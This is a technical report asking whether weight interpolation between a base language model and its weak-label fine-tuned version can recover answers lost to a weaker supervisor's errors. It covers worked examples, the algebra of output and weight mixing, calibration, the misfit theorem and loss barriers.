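# Interpolating weights between a base model and its weak-label fine-tuned version

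## The two models, the path between them and the question

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights slightly, many times, to bring the outputs closer to a target. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. In fine-tuning, a developer starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a much smaller set of labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct.

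Weight interpolation makes a new model by averaging the weights of two existing ones. Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning undoes part of the fine-tuning. There seems to be little reason to do this when the labels were right, but more when a weaker, error-prone model supplied them, because the fine-tuned model may have learned some of that model's mistakes. Undoing part of the training might restore right answers that those mistakes displaced, or it might only make the model worse at the task by moving it back towards its earlier answers.

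### A strong model with a weak supervisor

In the standard experiment, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels and used it as a supervisor. The supervisor labelled examples it had not trained on, getting some wrong. These labels are the weak labels, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on them. The larger model is the base model before this fine-tuning and the weak-label model after it. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the base model on true labels as a ceiling.

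Most of their language experiments used 22 public datasets, which they converted into two-choice questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. They split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. The main measure is ground-truth accuracy, the share of test items a model answers correctly according to the true labels.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the weak-label model would reproduce its supervisor, errors included. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because the base model already represents many tasks well and weak labels might only need to show it which task to do. Their student models usually did beat their supervisors, but they also agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. This can only happen if the students share some of the supervisors' errors. Systematic errors, such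 as a tendency to reject long answers, are more dangerous than random ones because a student can learn the pattern and apply it to new questions.

Theorists disagree about why the student does not copy everything from its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several existing explanations, including the student's greater capacity and early stopping, which ends fine-tuning before the student has absorbed the supervisor's errors. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, pretraining can give the student a starting point from which it improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. If this result carries over to real networks, a mixture with the base model would have to remove that bias.

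Burns and colleagues summarised each experiment with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-label model} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the weak-label model 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones.

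This formula doesn't include the base model's accuracy. If the base model in the example could already answer 72% of the items, fine-tuning would have lowered its accuracy, but PGR would still be 0.5. Burns and colleagues found that on chess puzzles, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Plain accuracy is therefore the better measure for comparing the base model with the weak-label model.

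### The path and its two ends

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the base model and $\theta_1$ for those of the weak-label model. Each mixture has the weights

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The mixing coefficient α is the share of the fine-tuned weights. The formula gives the base model at α = 0 and the weak-label model at α = 1. A weight that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after it is 0.25 at α = 0.5. The path is the set of all models between the two ends. None of them needs further training, and each takes as much compute to run as the base model. Output mixing instead runs both models on every question and averages their scores.

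Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) applied this formula to image classifiers in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They pointed out that mixing with the pretrained model makes sense only if that model can already do the task "zero-shot", without any fine-tuning. Otherwise the base model has no answers to contribute.

For language models, whether the condition holds depends on the network's final layer. In a pretrained model, this layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. For two-way questions, Burns and colleagues replaced it with a two-output classification head. They copied the output weights for the tokens "0" and "1" into the head instead of initializing it randomly, so before fine-tuning it produces the scores the base model would have given each as the next token. The higher score is the base model's answer, which is sensible only if the prompt explains what 0 and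 1 stand for. Even then, Burns and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes and much better for the largest.

With a randomly initialized head, the experiment could not measure the base model's beliefs. The base model would score around 50% however much it had learned in pretraining, because random weights would map its internal state to answers. Moving from the weak-label model towards the base model would then add noise instead of those beliefs. Accuracy might fall for that reason alone, and any questions the base model got right would be right by chance.

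OpenAI's public code for the study, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), starts the head at zero, unlike the paper, so at α = 0 both outputs tie on every question. For any α above 0, the mixed head is the trained head multiplied by α, which scales both scores equally and doesn't change which is larger. Each of these mixtures therefore gives the same answers as a partly restored network with the fully trained head, and the accuracy curve can jump as soon as α leaves 0. Changing how the code initializes the head before tracing the path would avoid this. The study's reward-modelling task, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, has a similar problem for interpolation because its head starts from the output weights of an arbitrary token. Chess needs no new head because the model writes out its move both before and after fine-tuning.

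### Truth lost and skill gained

Once the base model has real answers, the test items fall into four groups, according to whether the base model and the supervisor each get them right. The table continues the example above with invented counts for 1,000 items. The supervisor still scores 60% and the weak-label model 70%, as before, and the base model scores 62%.

| Base model | Supervisor | Items | Weak-label model right | Weak-label model wrong |
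|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 400 | 390 | 10 |
| right | wrong | 220 | 110 | 110 (truth lost to supervisor errors) |
| wrong | right | 200 | 170 (task skill gained) | 30 |
| wrong | wrong | 180 | 30 | 150 |

"Truth lost to supervisor errors" covers items that the base model got right but on which the weak-label model gives the supervisor's wrong answer. If a question has only two possible answers and the supervisor is wrong, any wrong answer from the weak-label model matches the supervisor's. The supervisor's labels for test items aren't used in training, so copying here means that the weak-label model has learned the supervisor's tendencies and applied them to new questions. "Task skill gained" covers items that the base model got wrong but on which the weak-label model gives the supervisor's correct answer.

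The count of 110 lost items overstates how much can be recovered, because the base model can get items right by guessing. On a balanced two-way task, guessing gets half the items right on average. If a base model with 62% accuracy knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, it knows only 24% of the answers and gets another 38% right by luck. Restoring its guesses gains some items but loses about as many others.

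*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar table, averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, but with a strong model fine-tuned on true labels in place of the base model. On items that only this strong model got right, the weak-label model scored 71.9%, so it got about 28% of them wrong, as the supervisor had. On items that only the supervisor got right, the weak-label model scored 42.2%. Fine-tuning on true labels may have taught the strong model to answer items it could not answer before, so the 28% is not an estimate of truth lost in the sense used here. On average, the strong models scored 75.1% before fine-tuning and 82.5% after fine-tuning on weak labels, so a mixture of the two would have to average more than 82.5% to be worth using.

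### Three shapes for the accuracy curve

The curve of ground-truth accuracy against α can take one of three shapes. In the invented example, it starts at 62% and ends at 70%. If the mixture at α = 0.5 regains 60 of the 110 lost items, the shape depends on how many of the weak-label model's 700 correct answers it loses.

If the mixture gives up 30, it scores 73%, more than either of the two models. Recovery means a peak like this somewhere between them. The peak alone does not prove that the regained items are ones the base model had right and lost by learning the supervisor's errors. Fine-tuning can also make the model fail items that the base model and supervisor both had right, like the 10 in the top row, and a mixture might score higher by regaining those. Distinguishing the two cases requires counting the regained items by group.

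If the mixture loses 70 items, it scores 69%. This is a trade, because the mixture regains some items but loses task skill in exchange. If the same holds all along the path, no mixture beats the better of the two models. The 69% is still well above 66%, the midpoint of a straight line between the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues use that line as a baseline, since anyone can reach it by choosing at random which model answers each question. A score above the line shows that mixing is better than random switching, but it does not show recovery.

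*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to take the trade seriously. It analyses training that balances a model's original data against weak labels, and concludes that mixing two biased sources cannot, in general, give an estimate that converges on the truth as data accumulate. This is a weaker argument against recovery than it may seem, because a mixture can be biased and still be more accurate than either source. For example, if the truth is 10 and two biased estimates are 8 and 13, their average of 10.5 is closer to the truth than either estimate.

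Finally, if the mixture loses 150 items, it scores 61%, and the curve dips below both ends. This can happen because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging two networks trained from different random weights typically yields a model no better than chance. The base model and the weak-label model share a starting point, so such a collapse is less likely, but a milder dip is still possible.

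### Why the question matters, and the state of the evidence

Burns and colleagues designed their experiment as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem they expected to become pressing. A person who cannot follow a million lines of code will mislabel some of it, and a model trained on those labels may learn to say what the person would have said. If mixing in the base model's weights recovered the truth, it would be a remedy that needs very little compute. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents develop methods for the same setup. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat-preference task where methods tuned by two of the human researchers had reached 0.23. One of the agents' better methods used the frozen base model's own answers to correct the weak labels. When the researchers tried it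 at production scale, they saw no gain beyond noise, which they attributed to the base model having only faint preferences on that data. Weight interpolation also relies on the base model and could fail for the same reason.

Burns and colleagues also named two ways in which their stand-in differs from the real problem, and these have opposite implications for interpolation. Future models may be much better at imitating people than today's strong models are at imitating weak ones, which would leave more truth for interpolation to recover. But today's base models have probably seen many of the benchmark questions, or similar ones, in pretraining. A future model's superhuman knowledge may be harder to elicit, and interpolating toward its base weights may then recover few right answers.

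Nobody appears to have published the accuracy curve along this path for a language model fine-tuned on weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried something similar, a running average of the weights during fine-tuning, and saw no improvement in trials they described as preliminary. Their method averages successive stages of training and does not deliberately move the finished model back towards the base. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from mixtures of models fine-tuned on correct labels, work on other kinds of label error, and weak-to-strong experiments that measured only the two ends of the path.

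## What mixing weights does to predictions, in theory

Algebra limits the shapes the curve can take, even when the curve hasn't been measured. Output mixing is much easier to analyse than weight interpolation because each mixed score is a weighted average of two known scores. That analysis applies to weight interpolation only to the extent that the two methods agree.

### When weight interpolation equals output mixing

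The last layer of a classifier multiplies an internal description of the input, $g(x)$, by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce a score for each answer. If fine-tuning changes only this layer, the base model and the fine-tuned model share the same $g(x)$, and

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha W_1\big]=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0+\alpha\, g(x)^\top W_1 .$$

The left side is weight interpolation and the right side is output mixing, so the two are the same in this case, as Wortsman and colleagues state. The equality holds for the raw scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities.

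Fine-tuning the whole network also changes $g(x)$, so the equality no longer holds. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Both weights are 1 before fine-tuning and 2 after it, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1 before and 4 after. Output mixing at α = 0.5 gives 2.5. Weight interpolation sets both weights to 1.5 and gives 2.25, which is 0.25 lower. If fine-tuning had moved the weights only to 1.1, a change one tenth as large, the two methods would give 1.105 and 1.1025, and the gap would be one hundredth as large.

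The same pattern holds in general. Write $\delta=\theta_1-\theta_0$ for the change in the weights, $f$ for one of the network's scores and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. To leading order,

$$f(\theta(\alpha))-\big[(1-\alpha)f(\theta_0)+\alpha f(\theta_1)\big]\approx-\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

Wortsman and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if the score is a linear function of the weights all along the path. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that the gap otherwise shrinks with the square of the distance between the models. But *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) points out that a larger move is harmless if it is in directions where the network's gradients stay the same.

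The second-order difference between averaging weights and averaging predictions is not always negligible. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) reports a test on an image classifier with several sets of weights saved close together during training. The predicted probabilities of consecutive sets differed by 0.126 on average, measured as the length of the difference vector. The probabilities from averaged weights differed from the averaged probabilities by 0.079, more than half as much. Wortsman and colleagues also saw the two methods differ in practice, although they expect the linear approximation to work better in fine-tuning than early in training.

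Long or aggressive fine-tuning makes the linear approximation less reliable. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives an error bound for averages of several fine-tuned models, part of which grows with the number of training steps and the square of the learning rate. In the paper's image experiments, overtrained models merged badly. These experiments merged models fine-tuned for different tasks, not a base model with its own fine-tuned version. Still, the approximation is poorly suited to a weak-label model that has trained for many passes over its labels, and accuracy may even dip at intermediate mixing weights.

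Where the two methods differ, neither is always better. *Model soups* (2022), a study of averaging fine-tuned models, gives an approximation for the difference in cross-entropy loss, the usual training measure for classifiers:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{weights}}-\mathcal L_{\text{outputs}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal L_{\text{weights}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\operatorname{Var}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).$$

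Here β rescales the scores so that the model's confidence is about right. $\Delta f_Y$ is the change in answer $Y$'s score between the two endpoint models, and the variance is over answers drawn from the mixed model's predicted probabilities. If the loss along the path is valley-shaped, the curvature term favours weight interpolation. The variance term always favours output mixing. It is small when the endpoint models give similar scores or the mixed model is confident. These conditions are least likely to hold on questions where the base model and the weak-label model disagree, which matter most here. In the study's tests, the approximation tracked the real differences well except in runs with the highest learning rate, which had moved far from the starting weights.

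*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) treats the base and fine-tuned models as networks that each select features of the input in one layer and weigh them in the next. With output mixing at α = 0.5, a feature that both models use counts twice as much as a feature that only one uses. With weight interpolation at the same α, it counts four times as much, because averaging halves the unshared feature in both layers. If real networks behave this way, weight interpolation more strongly suppresses what fine-tuning added than output mixing does, including both patterns in the supervisor's errors and new task skill.

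### The best mixture under squared error

Suppose a model predicts a number, such as the probability that an answer is correct, and its error on an item is the prediction minus the truth. Call the base model's error $e_0$ and the fine-tuned model's error $e_1$. Let $E_0$ and $E_1$ be the averages of their squares over the test items, and let $C$ be the average of the product $e_0e_1$. Under output mixing, the error on each item is $(1-\alpha)e_0+\alpha e_1$. Squaring this and averaging gives

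$$E(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)^2E_0+\alpha^2E_1+2\alpha(1-\alpha)C .$$

The slope of this curve is zero at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{E_0-C}{E_0+E_1-2C}.$$

In 1969, Bates and Granger introduced this formula for combining two forecasts, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field. They assumed that neither forecast was systematically too high or too low. The derivation here doesn't need that assumption, because $E_0$, $E_1$ and $C$ already include any systematic error. In the earlier example with a truth of 10 and estimates of 8 and 13, the errors are −2 and 3, so $C$ is −6 and α* is 10/25, or 0.4, which gives a mixture of exactly 10.

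The denominator is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, so it is positive unless they always agree. α* is therefore above 0 only if $C$ is below $E_0$, and below 1 only if $C$ is below $E_1$. An intermediate mixture has lower error than both models only when both conditions hold. The second condition matters more if fine-tuning has helped. The slope of the error curve at α = 1 is $2(E_1-C)$, so moving slightly back towards the base model reduces the error only if $C$ is below the fine-tuned model's error, $E_1$.

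The table uses a base model with $E_0=0.20$ and a weak-label model with $E_1=0.16$.

| C | α* | Error at α = 0.5 | Lowest error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.14 | 0.1375, at α = 0.625 |
| 0.16 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.16, at α = 1 |
| 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.175 | 0.16, at α = 1 |

With $C=0.10$, a mixture reduces the error from 0.16 to 0.1375, which is recovery. With $C=0.16$, the weak-label model already has the lowest error, so mixing doesn't help. With $C=0.17$, the error is lowest beyond the weak-label model, at α = 1.5, where it falls to 0.155. Any move from the weak-label model back towards the base model increases the error.

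The threshold can also be written as a correlation. If each model's errors average to zero, the optimum lies outside the path between the two models when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, here √0.16/√0.20, or about 0.89. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) gives the same threshold for combining two measurements of one quantity. The correlations in the table are about 0.56, 0.89 and 0.95.

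The curve has another useful form. If $D$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, then

$$E(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)E_0+\alpha E_1-\alpha(1-\alpha)D .$$

For equal weights this is an identity of Krogh and Vedelsby from 1994, which *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) takes as its starting point. If the models disagree at all, the mixture's error is lower than the weighted average of their errors. For the mixture to beat the better model, $D$ has to exceed the difference between $E_0$ and $E_1$, which is 0.04 in the table. $D$ is 0.16, 0.04 and 0.02 in the three rows. Disagreement alone is therefore not evidence of recovery. A base model that is much worse at the task has to disagree a lot, and in the right places, to be worth mixing in.

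### Why shared errors matter

$C$ is high when the two models make large errors in the same direction on the same items. This can happen when the base model shares the supervisor's errors. If both learned the same popular misconception from similar pretraining text, fine-tuning on the weak labels reinforces it, and the base model has no better answer for mixing to restore. $C$ is also high when fine-tuning doesn't correct the base model's own mistakes, for instance on questions too hard for either model.

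The review of forecasting research gives a general reason to expect this. Errors cancel best when forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, which is rare because forecasters usually work from overlapping information. A base model and its fine-tuned version share more information than most pairs of forecasters, since the fine-tuned version began as a copy of the base model.

Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, found a similar problem in forecasting electricity demand. They combined the official day-ahead forecasts for seven European zones with two models that learn to correct them. Grid operators publish a provisional figure for actual demand soon afterwards and a settled figure later. When the correctors learned from the provisional figures, the combination predicted the settled figures better than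 the official forecast did in only four zones. When the correctors learned from the settled figures, the combination did better in all seven. The researchers attribute the difference to a shared bias that no weighted average of the forecasts could remove. The provisional figures are analogous to weak labels. The base model in a weak-to-strong experiment has not trained on the weak labels, so it does not necessarily share their bias, but it may have acquired the same bias in pretraining.

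For right-or-wrong questions, $C$ can never be negative, because a predicted probability can only be too low when the truth is 1 and too high when the truth is 0. The two models therefore never err in opposite directions, and the mixture's error on a single item is never smaller than the better model's. Recovery has to come from the two models being good on different items. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity still applies, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it for this kind of question. However, squared error can fall without accuracy improving. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, reduces the squared error without making any more answers right.

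### Two possible answers

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score. For a two-way question, define a model's margin as its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A positive margin means the model is right, and a larger margin means it is more confident. If scores mix linearly, the mixture's margin is

$$m(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,m_0+\alpha\, m_1 .$$

A weighted average of two margins with the same sign keeps that sign, so mixing can change the answer only on items where one model is right and the other is wrong. If the base model is right with a margin of 3 and the weak-label model is wrong with a margin of −1, the mixture is right for every α below 0.75 and wrong above it. Each disputed item switches once as α goes from 0 to 1, at a point that depends on the two models' relative confidence. At α = 0.5, the mixture gives the more confident model's answer,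 as would averaging the two models' probabilities instead of their scores.

In this example, the base model gets 72 of 100 items right and the weak-label model gets 78. The last two columns show how many the mixture at α = 0.5 gets right, depending on how often the correct model is more confident.

| Base model | Weak-label model | Items | Correct model usually more confident | Correct model usually less confident |
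|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| right | wrong | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| wrong | right | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **82** | **68** |

When the more confident model is usually right, the mixture corrects 8 of the weak-label model's errors, adds 4 new ones and scores 82%. When the more confident model is usually wrong, the mixture corrects 4 errors, adds 14 and scores 68%, which is lower than either model. If the more confident model were right on half of the items in each disputed group, the mixture would score 75%, the midpoint between the two models. The result depends on how often the more confident model is right. It can't be predicted from the two models' accuracies or how much they disagree, because each model's accuracy and the 30 disputed items are the same in every case.

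In this example, linear mixing keeps accuracy between 60% and 90%. It cannot correct the 10 items that both models get wrong, which include any on which the base model shares the supervisor's error. If interpolating the weights of a real network gives a right answer on one of those 10 items in a two-way test, or a wrong answer on one of the 60 that both models get right, the network's scores are not mixing linearly on that item. Counting such items is a simple check on whether the theory applies.

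### What confidence has to get right

Under ideal conditions, confidence is all one needs. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, proved that no other way of combining two models has a lower error rate than adding their scores, provided that

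- both models are calibrated,
- all answers are equally common, and
- the models' outputs are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed.

Adding the two models' scores multiplies their probabilities, which is the right way to combine independent evidence. Adding scores gives the same answers as mixing the weights at α = 0.5, so under these conditions the halfway mixture is at least as accurate as either original model.

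A base model and its weak-label version are unlikely to make predictions that are both independent and well calibrated. The two models share most of their knowledge, so their outputs are not independent. The weak-label model has also learned to match the supervisor's labels, so even if it is calibrated against those labels, it may not be calibrated against the truth.

Mixing by confidence is weakest against systematic label errors. Suppose first that the supervisor mislabels 20% of some kind of item at random. The student that best fits these labels gives the right answer a probability of 80%, a margin of about 1.4, so a confident mistake by the base model can override it. Now suppose the supervisor always rejects long answers, even correct ones. A student that learns this pattern rejects correct long answers with a probability close to 100%, and its margin can grow as long as training continues.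 The base model then needs an even larger margin in favor of accepting them to win at α = 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues analysed a similar case, mixing a standard model that relies on a misleading clue with a robust model that does not. If the clue is missing from the test items, the standard model's output favours no answer, so the mixture gives the same answers as the robust model. If the clue points to the wrong answer, the mixture's accuracy falls between those of the two models. By analogy, mixing in the base model should fill gaps in the weak-label model's knowledge more easily than it corrects errors that model has learned well.

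Fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident in general. Suppose it multiplies all of the weak-label model's margins by 3. That model's own answers don't change, but the mixture's can. If the models disagree on an item where the base model's margin is 2 and the weak-label model's was 1, the mixture at α = 0.5 would have given the base model's answer. Now the weak-label model's margin is 3, so the mixture gives its answer instead. With a large enough factor, the mixture at α = 0.5 gives the same answers as the weak-label model alone. In output mixing, a smaller α corrects this if the factor is the same for every item. With a factor of 3, α = 0.25 gives both models equal influence again (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). Uniform overconfidence therefore moves the peak of the accuracy curve towards the base model without lowering it. No choice of α can undo extra confidence that is concentrated on the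 copied errors.

Weight interpolation is harder to rebalance because the effect of scaling weights compounds across layers. In one example by Lin and colleagues, two models rely on different clues, each of which becomes unreliable on 90% of test items. Each model scores 91.9%, and their balanced mixture scores 97.3%. Multiplying one model's weights by more than √5 in both layers lowers the mixture's score by more than 3.4 points, even though that model's own accuracy doesn't change. They also found that a real image classifier was overconfident after ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of deliberately difficult images, its average confidence was over 70%, but its accuracy was 37%.

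A student may also inherit poor calibration from its supervisor. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, the student's average gap between confidence and accuracy differs from the supervisor's by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$, where $d$ measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the supervisor's. If $d$ is 0.01, the gaps differ by at most 10 percentage points. A student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will therefore be overconfident too, and its mistakes will weigh more in a mixture. Better-calibrated supervisors might make interpolation work better even if they were no more accurate.

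### More than two answers

When there are three or more possible answers, mixing two models that are both wrong can produce a model that is right. Lin and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One model has learned to associate grass with cows, and the other brown fur with camels.

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
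| Model that relies on fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mixture at α = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but each ranks "dog" second. Mixing lowers the scores of the two wrong favourites, and in this example "dog" wins for any α between 1/3 and 2/3. This works only if the models make different mistakes, so mixing would not have helped if both had predicted "cow". Two wrong models always make the same mistake when there are only two possible answers.

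Mixing can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the base model scores three answers 5, 4 and 0, and the weak-label model scores them 0, 4 and 5. The mixture at α = 0.5 scores them 2.5, 4 and 2.5, so it picks the middle answer, which neither model chose. If the base model was right, the mixture is wrong. The mixture still gets an item right when both models do, because an answer with the highest score in both also has the highest average.

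Most of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used had two possible answers. If scores mix linearly, a mixed model can't get such a question right when both the base model and the weak-label model get it wrong. Chess allows many moves, so mixing two models that both choose bad moves could still produce a good one, but only if their bad moves differ.

### The misfit theorem

A theorem about weak-to-strong training seems at first to favour moving away from the weak labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least its "misfit", meaning how far its predictions are from the weak labels. With every term an average squared difference,

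$$\text{student's true error}\;\le\;\text{supervisor's true error}-\text{misfit}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.09, the student's error is at most 0.16.

The theorem assumes squared loss on a task with numerical answers. The student's internal representation $g(x)$ is fixed, and fine-tuning picks a function of it from a convex set, one that contains every weighted average of its members. The set of all linear output layers is one example. Some function in the set must give the true answers when applied to $g(x)$, and the student must be the function in the set that best fits the weak labels over the whole population of inputs, not just a sample. The theorem places no conditions on the supervisor.

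In the proof, each function is a point, and the average squared difference between two functions is the squared distance between their points. The student is the point in the convex set closest to the supervisor. Because the truth is also in the set, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above. The researchers also proved a version without the last two assumptions, in which the truth only has to lie near the set and the student sees a finite sample. This version has extra error terms that shrink as the representation improves and the sample grows.

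The theorem compares the student with its supervisor and does not use the base model's predictions. It does not matter where training started, because the student is the best fit in the set. Suppose the set contains all linear output layers, including the base model's. A student with an error of 0.16 and a misfit of 0.09 is then compatible with a base model that has an error of 0.20 and any of the three values of $C$ in the earlier table. The theorem therefore holds whether mixing helps, does nothing or does harm.

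The theorem also does not apply to the mixtures, because it covers only the best fit to the weak labels. The mixtures all lie in the same convex set, and moving towards the base model increases the misfit, but the true error need not fall by the same amount. With $C=0.17$, the mixture at α = 0.5 has a misfit of 0.095. If the inequality held for it, its true error would be at most 0.155. Its actual error is 0.175, which is worse than the student's.

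The same geometry does help explain $C$. With linear output layers, the student's error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student's representation can express, and the misfit is the part it cannot. The misfit is at right angles to everything in the set, including the base model's error, so $C$ equals the average product of the base model's error and the supervisor's error. In this setting, mixing can improve on the weak-label model only if that product is smaller than the weak-label model's own squared error. Mixing has to remove some of the supervisor's error that remains after fine-tuning, while misfit measures the part that fine-tuning has already filtered out.

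The guarantee is weaker for classification. In 2025, Yao and colleagues extended the misfit result to another loss function for numerical predictions, with an added assumption about the models' confidence. For classification, they proved only that the student's loss differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. The bound therefore allows a student that disagrees more with its supervisor to be either much better or much worse than it.

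## The straight line compared with the route training took

Fine-tuning on weak labels changes the base model's weights in many small steps, along a path that can curve. Interpolation follows the straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights, so it generally produces weights that training never reached. A model with these weights may not work at all. If it does, its mix of correct answers and errors learned from the weak supervisor may differ from that of a model saved partway through training.

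### Loss barriers

A loss barrier is a stretch of the straight line on which mixtures do worse than the models at the line's two ends. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) defined the barrier's height as the highest error anywhere on the line minus the average error of the two ends. A "mode" is a set of weights at which training has reached a low loss, and they called two networks linearly mode connected if this height was about zero, which in practice meant under 2 percentage points.

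This definition suits two models that are about equally good. In the earlier example, the base model has an error of 38% and the weak-label model 30%, an average of 34%. The base model alone is 4 points above that average, so the formula would give a barrier of at least 4 points even if accuracy rose steadily along the path. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used a version that avoids the problem by comparing each mixture with the weighted average of the two ends:

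$$\text{barrier height}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\mathcal L(\theta(\alpha))-(1-\alpha)\mathcal L(\theta_0)-\alpha\,\mathcal L(\theta_1)\Big].$$

If we measure error instead of the loss $\mathcal L$, a barrier is any dip in accuracy below the straight line between the two models' scores. A path without a barrier can still involve a trade-off, as with the 69% mixture in the earlier example.

Frankle and colleagues tested five image classifiers. They made two copies of each network with the same random starting weights, then trained both on the same data in different random orders. Only the smallest network had no barrier between its copies. For the others, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. The researchers then trained each network for a while before copying it, and the barrier disappeared once this shared training reached 1.5% to 3% of the total for two networks on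 small images, and 16% to 20% for two networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two small-image networks gave the same result when each copy trained for the full original length after the split, so the shorter remaining training does not explain why the barrier disappeared. The shared training was enough to bring both copies to the same low-loss region.

Pretraining is a much longer period of shared training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier twice on each of several new tasks, including chest X-rays, clip art and quick drawings. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models, and some mixtures were slightly better than both. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights. Performance also improved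 in the middle of the line between models fine-tuned on different kinds of pictures, such as clip art and photographs.

These lines join two fine-tuned models, whereas this report concerns the line from a fine-tuned model back to its own starting point. Neyshabur and colleagues did not trace that line for the whole network, but their distance measurements suggest that it is not always longer. On photographs, the fine-tuned model was 165 units from the pretrained weights and 193 from the other fine-tuned model. On chest X-rays, which look much less like ImageNet, it was 237 units from the pretrained weights and 200 from the other fine-tuned model. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) also reports that weights move further when the new data differ more from the pretraining data, and that they may leave the flat region around the pretrained weights, where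 the loss changes little. A barrier between the base model and its fine-tuned version is therefore more likely when the task is unfamiliar.

Neyshabur and colleagues moved individual parts of the network back towards their starting values while leaving the rest fine-tuned. This hurt performance more for parts close to the output than for parts close to the input. If language models behave similarly, a value of α that is harmless in the early layers may cause damage in the late ones.

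### Models that rely on different cues

Starting from the same pretrained weights does not always prevent a barrier. Juneja and colleagues compared copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the starting weights of the classification head. One task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. "The nurse paid the driver" does not imply "The driver paid the nurse", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. All the models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but a set of misleading pairs like this one showed which models relied on shared words and which used sentence structure.

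Models of the same kind usually had no large barrier between them on the ordinary test data, but models of different kinds did. A second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, also produced distinct groups. More training did not reliably fix the models with the worse strategy. Those near the edge of their group sometimes drifted towards the better group, but those near the centre became more firmly part of their own group.

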